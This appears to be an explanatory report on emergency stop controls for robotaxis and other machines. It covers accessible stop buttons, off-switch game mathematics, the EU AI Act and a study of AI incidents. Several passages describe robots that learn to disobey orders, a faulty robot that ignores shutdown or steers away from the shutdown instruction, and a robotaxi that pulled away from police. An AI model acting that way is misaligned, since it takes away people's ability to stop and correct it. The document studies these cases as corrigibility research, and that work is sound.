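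A button that is easier to press is also easier to press by accident. The blind rider who accidentally set off Zoox's emergency call had touched the button only lightly. Requiring a gentle press for half a second would prevent a brief touch from triggering the button without making it hard to press. Someone with a severe tremor may still find this difficult, so riders should also be able to use a voice command or a switch on their own phone.

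Waymo already offers several accessible ways to control the car or reach staff.

- It tests its app with the screen readers on Android phones and iPhones, so a blind rider can find controls by sound.
- Riders who are deaf or have difficulty speaking can reach support staff by text chat.
- An audio setting explains what the car is doing, such as why it is giving way.

The audio setting could prevent some needless stops. A blind rider who feels the car brake hard for no apparent reason may well think something has gone wrong. A spoken explanation gives them some of the information a sighted rider gets by looking out the window.

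Waymo sends a conventional van with a human driver to riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle. This may be safer in one respect, because the driver can hear a call for help and notice a rider who has fallen ill. But designers still have to work out where a stop button should go in a driverless van for someone who can't leave their wheelchair.

### Four ways to share the decision

Companies could give everyone the same stop button, have staff confirm each stop, let a guardian control the car, or use cabin sensors to detect trouble. Nobody seems to have compared these options with real riders, so the table below is based on reasoning and the cases above.

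| Option | Missed stops | Needless stops | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same button for all | Few among riders who can use it, but no help to an unconscious rider | Some from children, drunk riders and accidental presses | Needs no personal information |
| Staff confirm before the car stops | More, especially if the link fails or the rider can't communicate | Fewest | Staff may hear and see the cabin |
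| A guardian can stop the car | Prevents a few, if the guardian learns of the danger | Some from worried guardians who can't see the road | The guardian can follow the rider's movements |
| Sensors can stop the car | Prevents some when nobody can press a button | Some from false alarms | Monitors every rider throughout the trip |

Waiting for staff to confirm a stop would be the riskiest choice. According to Waymo's safety plan, staff typically answer calls and chats within 60 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels more than 800 metres in 60 seconds. If one press both starts the stop and calls staff, as in the motorway example, the car avoids this delay and staff can still help a confused rider continue. A child would have the same power to stop the car as an adult, and the company would have to accept some needless stops.

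Sensors would be better used to call for help than to stop the car. A rider slumped in a seat may only be asleep, and braking in a traffic lane would put them in danger. Even if the rider were ill, stopping there would not treat the illness. If the sensors detect smoke, however, the car needs to stop whether or not anyone is awake, and a false alarm would usually mean only a few minutes' wait at the kerb.

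Cameras also intrude on riders' privacy more than a smoke or breathing sensor would. Waymo records video during trips, and its staff may watch live "in more urgent circumstances", according to *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*. The company says it doesn't use facial recognition. A sensor that detected only breathing would reveal much less, although riders would still need to know how long the company kept the readings.

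A guardian's control is harder to justify when the rider is a teenager who can press the stop button. A parent tracking the car on a map may panic when it takes a detour, and stopping it could leave the child somewhere worse. The parent could instead ask an agent to check on the child. The same arrangement might suit an adult with dementia, whose carer may be the first to realise that the trip is a mistake. It would need the rider's consent where possible, because an abusive partner or relative could use the same access to track someone trying to get away.

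## When a machine should obey a stop command from someone who may be wrong

A trained attendant, a drunk passenger and a six-year-old may all be able to reach the same stop button, but they aren't equally likely to be right. Under competence-conditioned deference, a machine obeys a person's stop command more readily the more likely that person is to be right. Simple mathematics supports this approach, and also shows that it matters a great deal how safely the machine can stop. But the machine has to judge how likely the person is to be right, and that judgment may be wrong.

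### What a machine gains by letting a person stop it

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for that person. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch, announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth *U* to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only an estimate of it.

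The robot's gain from waiting, compared with deciding alone, is:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E is the average over all the values of *U* the robot considers possible, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the robot proceed. The first term is the average result if the person decides. The second is the best average result the robot can get by deciding alone, which it does by acting if the average of *U* is positive and switching off otherwise.

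If the person always chooses correctly, Δ, the robot's expected gain from waiting for the person's decision, is never negative, because the person allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Δ is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and it expects to lose by waiting if the person might make a mistake.

The result holds only if the person's choice carries information about *U*. If the off switch were triggered at random, a robot that waited would never do better than one that acted on its own estimate.

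To allow for mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

When β is close to zero the person is almost always right, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

The term π′(*U*) measures how sharply the person's choice responds to the real value of the action, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the person is discerning, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and the person's choices are close to random.

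Their example of the second situation is a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and a toddler could hardly understand a fault, so they think it would be irresponsible to offer the child "a big red off switch". The argument rests on the child's limited reasoning, so they add that it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, who may still be an excellent judge of when to stop the car.

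Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible. In the simulations, robots with exaggerated uncertainty deferred more but did less good for the person, and this drawback grew when they had more actions to choose from. A similar drawback appeared in practice during San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions for people to confirm that they could cross.

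### A safer stop for a less reliable passenger

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler model in which the person makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability. The model makes it easy to work through an example with invented numbers.

Suppose that continuing a trip is safe with probability 0.95, which is worth +1, and dangerous with probability 0.05, which is worth −10. A car that ignores its passenger averages 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. The passenger mistakenly presses the stop button in a share *e* of the safe cases and fails to press it in the same share of the dangerous ones.

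If stopping carries no penalty, the value of obeying the passenger is 0.95(1 − *e*) − 0.5*e*, or 0.95 − 1.45*e*. This exceeds 0.45 when *e* is below 0.34. If the car stops in traffic, with a penalty of 2, the value is 0.85 − 3.25*e*, and *e* must be below 0.12. If the car pulls over instead, with a penalty of 0.2, the value is 0.94 − 1.63*e* and the limit rises to about 0.30.

| Passenger's error rate | Ignore the passenger | Obey, free stop | Obey, stop in traffic | Obey, pull over |
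|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.45 | 0.29 |

Over 1,000 trips, a passenger who errs one time in five presses the button needlessly 190 times and correctly 40 times. If the car pulls over, each needless stop loses 1.2 and each correct one saves 9.8, for a net gain of 164. If it stops in traffic, each needless stop loses 3 and each correct one saves only 8, for a net loss of 250. The car should therefore obey this passenger if it can pull over, even though more than four in five of the presses are mistaken. A company worried about unreliable passengers may do better to improve how the car stops than to restrict the button.

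It would be bad to give the toddler a button that halted the car in a fast lane, but it might be reasonable to provide one that brought the car to the kerb and called a member of staff.

These numbers aren't realistic. Far fewer than one trip in 20 is dangerous, and a fatal crash is much worse than ten times as bad as a good trip is good. Real people also don't make both kinds of error equally often. A sleeping passenger misses every danger but never presses the button needlessly, so promising to obey that passenger does no harm. Even when the stop is in traffic, a passenger who notices only half the dangers is worth obeying if he or she presses needlessly in fewer than about 7% of the safe cases. A company setting such limits properly would need records of both needless presses and missed dangers, and the missed dangers are much harder to count.

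### Robots that learn when to disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives many orders and learns from them what the person wants. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the person ordered:

Autonomy advantage = E[*R*(robot's action) − *R*(ordered action)]

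A robot that always obeys does no better than the person's orders, mistakes included. To do better, it must sometimes disobey. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot, with a correct model of the person, never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order.

They tested this in simulations. In each round, a simulated person ordered one of ten actions. Each action had ten features, which for a car might include speed and comfort, and the person's preferences were weights showing how much each feature mattered to them. The person usually favoured better actions but made mistakes. The robot estimated the weights from past orders and chose the action that scored best, even if the person had ordered a different one.

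The learning robot did better than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage grew toward the maximum possible. As it learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed an order only when that was the best option. When people were more erratic, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying, but it learned more slowly because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

But when the robot's model left out some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. Extra, irrelevant features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

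Milli and colleagues also tried a partial remedy. The robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking how often its model would have led it to obey each one had it been the first. If the model often failed this test, the robot kept obeying. This improved the results when features were missing from the model and did not worsen them in the long run when none were. They advised aiming eventually for robots that choose when to obey, but making robots err towards obedience in the meantime.

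This method suits a passenger's everyday preferences, such as a quieter route, better than it suits emergency stops. Many passengers will never press an emergency button, and hardly any will press one ten times, so a car would have almost nothing to learn from. The paper's example of justified disobedience is also easier to accept than refusing to stop. In it, a self-driving car prevents a child from accidentally turning on manual driving, which would put the child in charge of a moving vehicle.

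### Signs of competence and how they fail

A machine can't observe a person's error rate directly, so it would have to infer it from signs. Each of these signs has failed, or could easily fail, in the kinds of cases already described.

| Sign | Why it suggests competence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Somebody chose this person to decide | The captain had final authority at Überlingen, but the copilot without official duties was right |
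| Key or code | Only authorised people should have it | A thief can use it, and an authorised person may not have it to hand in an emergency |
| Training | The person has practised what to do | The driver in the Hokuriku Tunnel had practised stopping at once, which was the wrong response there |
| Position | The person can see, hear or smell the danger | A colleague at a robot's control panel may have a good view of the cell and still miss the technician inside |
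| Observed state | A calm, sober adult usually judges better | Low blood sugar can look like drunkenness, and a frightened passenger may have good reason to be frightened |

Most of these signs describe how well a person judges in general. In an emergency, it often matters more whether that person has noticed something the machine hasn't. A child in a smoke-filled cabin knows more about the smoke than a trained remote operator, whose camera may show nothing unusual. When someone orders a stop, where they are therefore deserves more weight than their training or rank. Training matters more for a restart than for a stop, because the person has to know what to check.

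Observed state is the sign most likely to be unfair, but also the most tempting for a robotaxi company, since cabin cameras and microphones could detect it automatically. Software that treats slurred speech as a reason to ignore a stop command would ignore some people with speech impairments or strokes, who may urgently need the car to stop.

### When the machine is the one that is wrong

People need a stop control most when the machine's own assessment has failed. If the machine checks whether a stop command is right before obeying it, it relies on that same assessment and may ignore the one person who has noticed the fault.

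*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can make a robot disregard a person's orders. The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which. In one case out of ten, the code has a plus sign instead of a minus, and the robot values the gamble at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty robot takes the gamble whatever the person orders.

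In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and the gamble is bad. Losing 50 each time lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot could ever earn, so no set of orders can give the person a net gain. Adding a shutdown instruction that the robot may weigh against its other options doesn't help, because the faulty robot scores shutting down as zero and still expects a large reward for continuing.

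Carey then makes the robot obey shutdown instructions automatically, whatever it expects to gain by continuing. The person orders the safe option and, if the robot takes the gamble anyway, orders it to shut down. The result is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

In the worked example, a smaller error could have the same effect. A car that would have to stop in traffic should obey anyone who errs less than about 12% of the time. If its software puts the chance of danger at 0.5% when the real figure is 5%, the limit it calculates falls to about 1.3%. The car would then ignore a passenger who errs 5% of the time, though obeying that passenger is clearly worthwhile. Pulling over is safer and would raise the calculated limit to about 4%, but the car would still ignore that passenger.

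Some published guarantees that a machine will obey a stop command also depend on conditions that wouldn't hold for a passenger. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine that learns people's preferences will respect their wish to shut it down if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. The proof therefore doesn't cover a passenger who smells smoke that the car can't detect, and such cases are one of the main reasons for having a stop button.

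Carey also found a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. If the software treats two different actions as the same one, it will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test and then carry out the wrong action every time. For example, a car's software might record "stop now" and "stop at the next convenient place" as the same instruction. Its predictions would appear to match every order, and the car would then drive past the person who needed it to stop now.

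*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, citing Milli and colleagues, or a bug, citing Carey. Both sides want machines to obey while their models may be wrong, and they disagree mainly about whether a machine can reliably detect that its model is wrong. Carey's doubts about this seem well founded. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software repeatedly mispredicted a pedestrian's path.

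Carey's examples are deliberately simple, so they show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. They also cover only what a person could achieve by giving the right instructions, and leave out the harm a machine could do by automatically obeying the wrong ones. That harm can be serious when a vehicle stops in traffic.

### Limiting what the machine may decide

#### Roles fixed in advance

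Designers can account for people's competence by deciding beforehand what each control does and who can reach it. In a robotaxi, the passenger's button might make the car pull over within a set time, while an attendant's button stops it immediately. The company could base these choices on records of how often each group had been right, and a regulator could check them. The car would then obey each button without having to work out who pressed it or why.

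Fixed roles are crude because they give a retired lorry driver in the back seat the same stop button as a confused tourist. They also give no protection against someone who abuses a role, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. But people can examine a fixed rule before an accident, which is much harder with a judgement that software makes in half a second.

Even a fixed rule must be programmed carefully. Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that ordinary scoring can't express the rule "never disobey a shutdown command", because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward. Instead, designers have to rank the stop command above every other goal. Carey suggests also putting the shutdown function in a small, separate module that can override everything else and is simple enough for engineers to verify.

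A separate shutdown module is not enough if the machine can avoid triggering it. In another of Carey's examples, the faulty robot takes a route on which it never receives the shutdown instruction. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes even a properly working robot shut down instead of doing its job.

#### Delay instead of refusal

A machine could also be allowed to delay a stop briefly but not to refuse it, somewhat as a train driver in Europe has about ten seconds to respond to an alarm before the brakes come on. The delay gives a car time to reach the kerb, which reduces the harm from a needless stop without anyone having to judge whether the passenger is right.

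Delay is also risky, because the danger may strike while the car is still looking for a place to stop. In the worked example, with a passenger who never errs, pulling over is better than stopping in traffic only if the danger strikes during the delay in fewer than about 18% of the dangerous cases. With a passenger who errs one time in ten, that limit rises to about 57%, because more of the stops are needless and there is more benefit in making them gentle. The car should therefore stop faster for an attendant with a good record than for a passenger. A fire is an exception for both, because it is likely to get worse during the delay.

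The delay also needs a fixed maximum that the machine can't extend.

#### Competence tests for restarting only

The remaining option is to let anyone stop the machine and test competence only before it restarts, so a child could stop a robotaxi but not restart it. This makes sense because wrongly rejecting someone who wants to restart a car makes the passengers wait, while wrongly rejecting someone who wants to stop it may kill them.

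Waiting can leave passengers stranded, as happened on Wuhan's ring road. The test should therefore apply only to resuming the trip. The car may still move itself to a nearby safe place if its own checks show that it can do so safely.

These three measures work well together and leave the machine little reason to judge the person giving the command, but they depend on the machine having a safe way to stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises "shutdown instructability", a demanding definition of obedience by Carey and Everitt. One of its conditions is that shutting down is never harmful. An aircraft in flight can't meet that condition as a parked car can, so it needs a rule about where to land more than one about whom to obey.

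### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also deals with the overseer's competence in advance. It sets separate requirements for the system and the person overseeing it, and doesn't require the system to judge whether that person is competent.

The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the design of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to override its output, and the design should help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

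At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person wrongly confirms one match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both wrongly confirm about one in 100.

Requiring two people to agree would be a poor rule for stop buttons. If each person independently misses one danger in ten, requiring both to press would leave 19 dangers in 100 without a stop. Letting either person press would leave only one in 100, although needless stops would become more common. Requiring agreement makes more sense for risky actions, such as an arrest or a restart.

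The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Authority matters as much as skill, because an employee who understands a fault but fears being blamed for lost production may not press the stop button.

Neither article says what a system should do when a passenger or a bystander presses stop. Perez adds that the Act doesn't define a "safe state" and that no public authority may use the stop function itself.

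Both articles were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type of system, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in employment or education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into products covered by EU safety law | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

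The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities among the reasons for the changes. It also relaxes a general duty to train staff. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but needn't guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. The stricter competence requirement in Article 26 remains.

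Factory robots will mostly follow other rules. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves technical requirements to machinery legislation. The European Commission may add AI requirements to that legislation. This seems sensible for stop controls, since machinery standards already specify in detail what an emergency stop must do, while Article 14 covers it in a single clause.

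### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. After Perez excluded cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

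Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these 1,213 cases, about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended the system 76 times, government agencies intervened 58 times, courts intervened 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access 34 times. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest thing to a stop button, stopped it in only 32 cases.

Most of the incidents involve things like deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, and only 120 involve systems that act with considerable independence, such as robotaxis. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a stop that prevented all harm. For both reasons, the study doesn't show that people fail to press the button four times out of five. Needless stops that hurt nobody would be missing too, so the study can't supply the error rates that the worked example needs.

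The line between a stop and no stop is sometimes hard to follow. Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing after the death in Tempe as a stop. A shopping mall also withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a small child, but Perez classifies that incident as having no stop because the harm was already over. The two AI models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed beforehand, and corrected five of 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed.

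In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had put it in place. Across all types of AI, the missing element was usually legal authority. For the more independent systems, it was technology in 30 of 35 cases, and 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a machine on the road is more likely to lack a working stop than to lack someone with the right to use it.

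Machines very rarely resisted a stop. Perez found two examples, one of them a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022, and even that car may not have been resisting the officer. At least in this database, machines that overrule people trying to stop them are a much smaller problem than machines nobody stops.

Perez also surveyed forty sets of rules on AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI-generated content, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. The California law requires a company to withdraw a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labelling, which is very different from an emergency stop.

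The survey leaves out vehicle codes and other laws on existing activities that now use AI, so it omits rules for driverless cars like the European Commission's or California's. It therefore understates how much law there is on stopping machines.

Of the forty laws, only the European and Vietnamese laws and one of the South Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is running. The South Korean law lets the head of a government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and whoever receives the request must comply unless there is "good cause" not to. This gives a company some of the discretion a machine would have under competence-conditioned deference, but the company can be made to explain its refusal afterwards. None of the forty laws fully specifies when a stopped system may restart.
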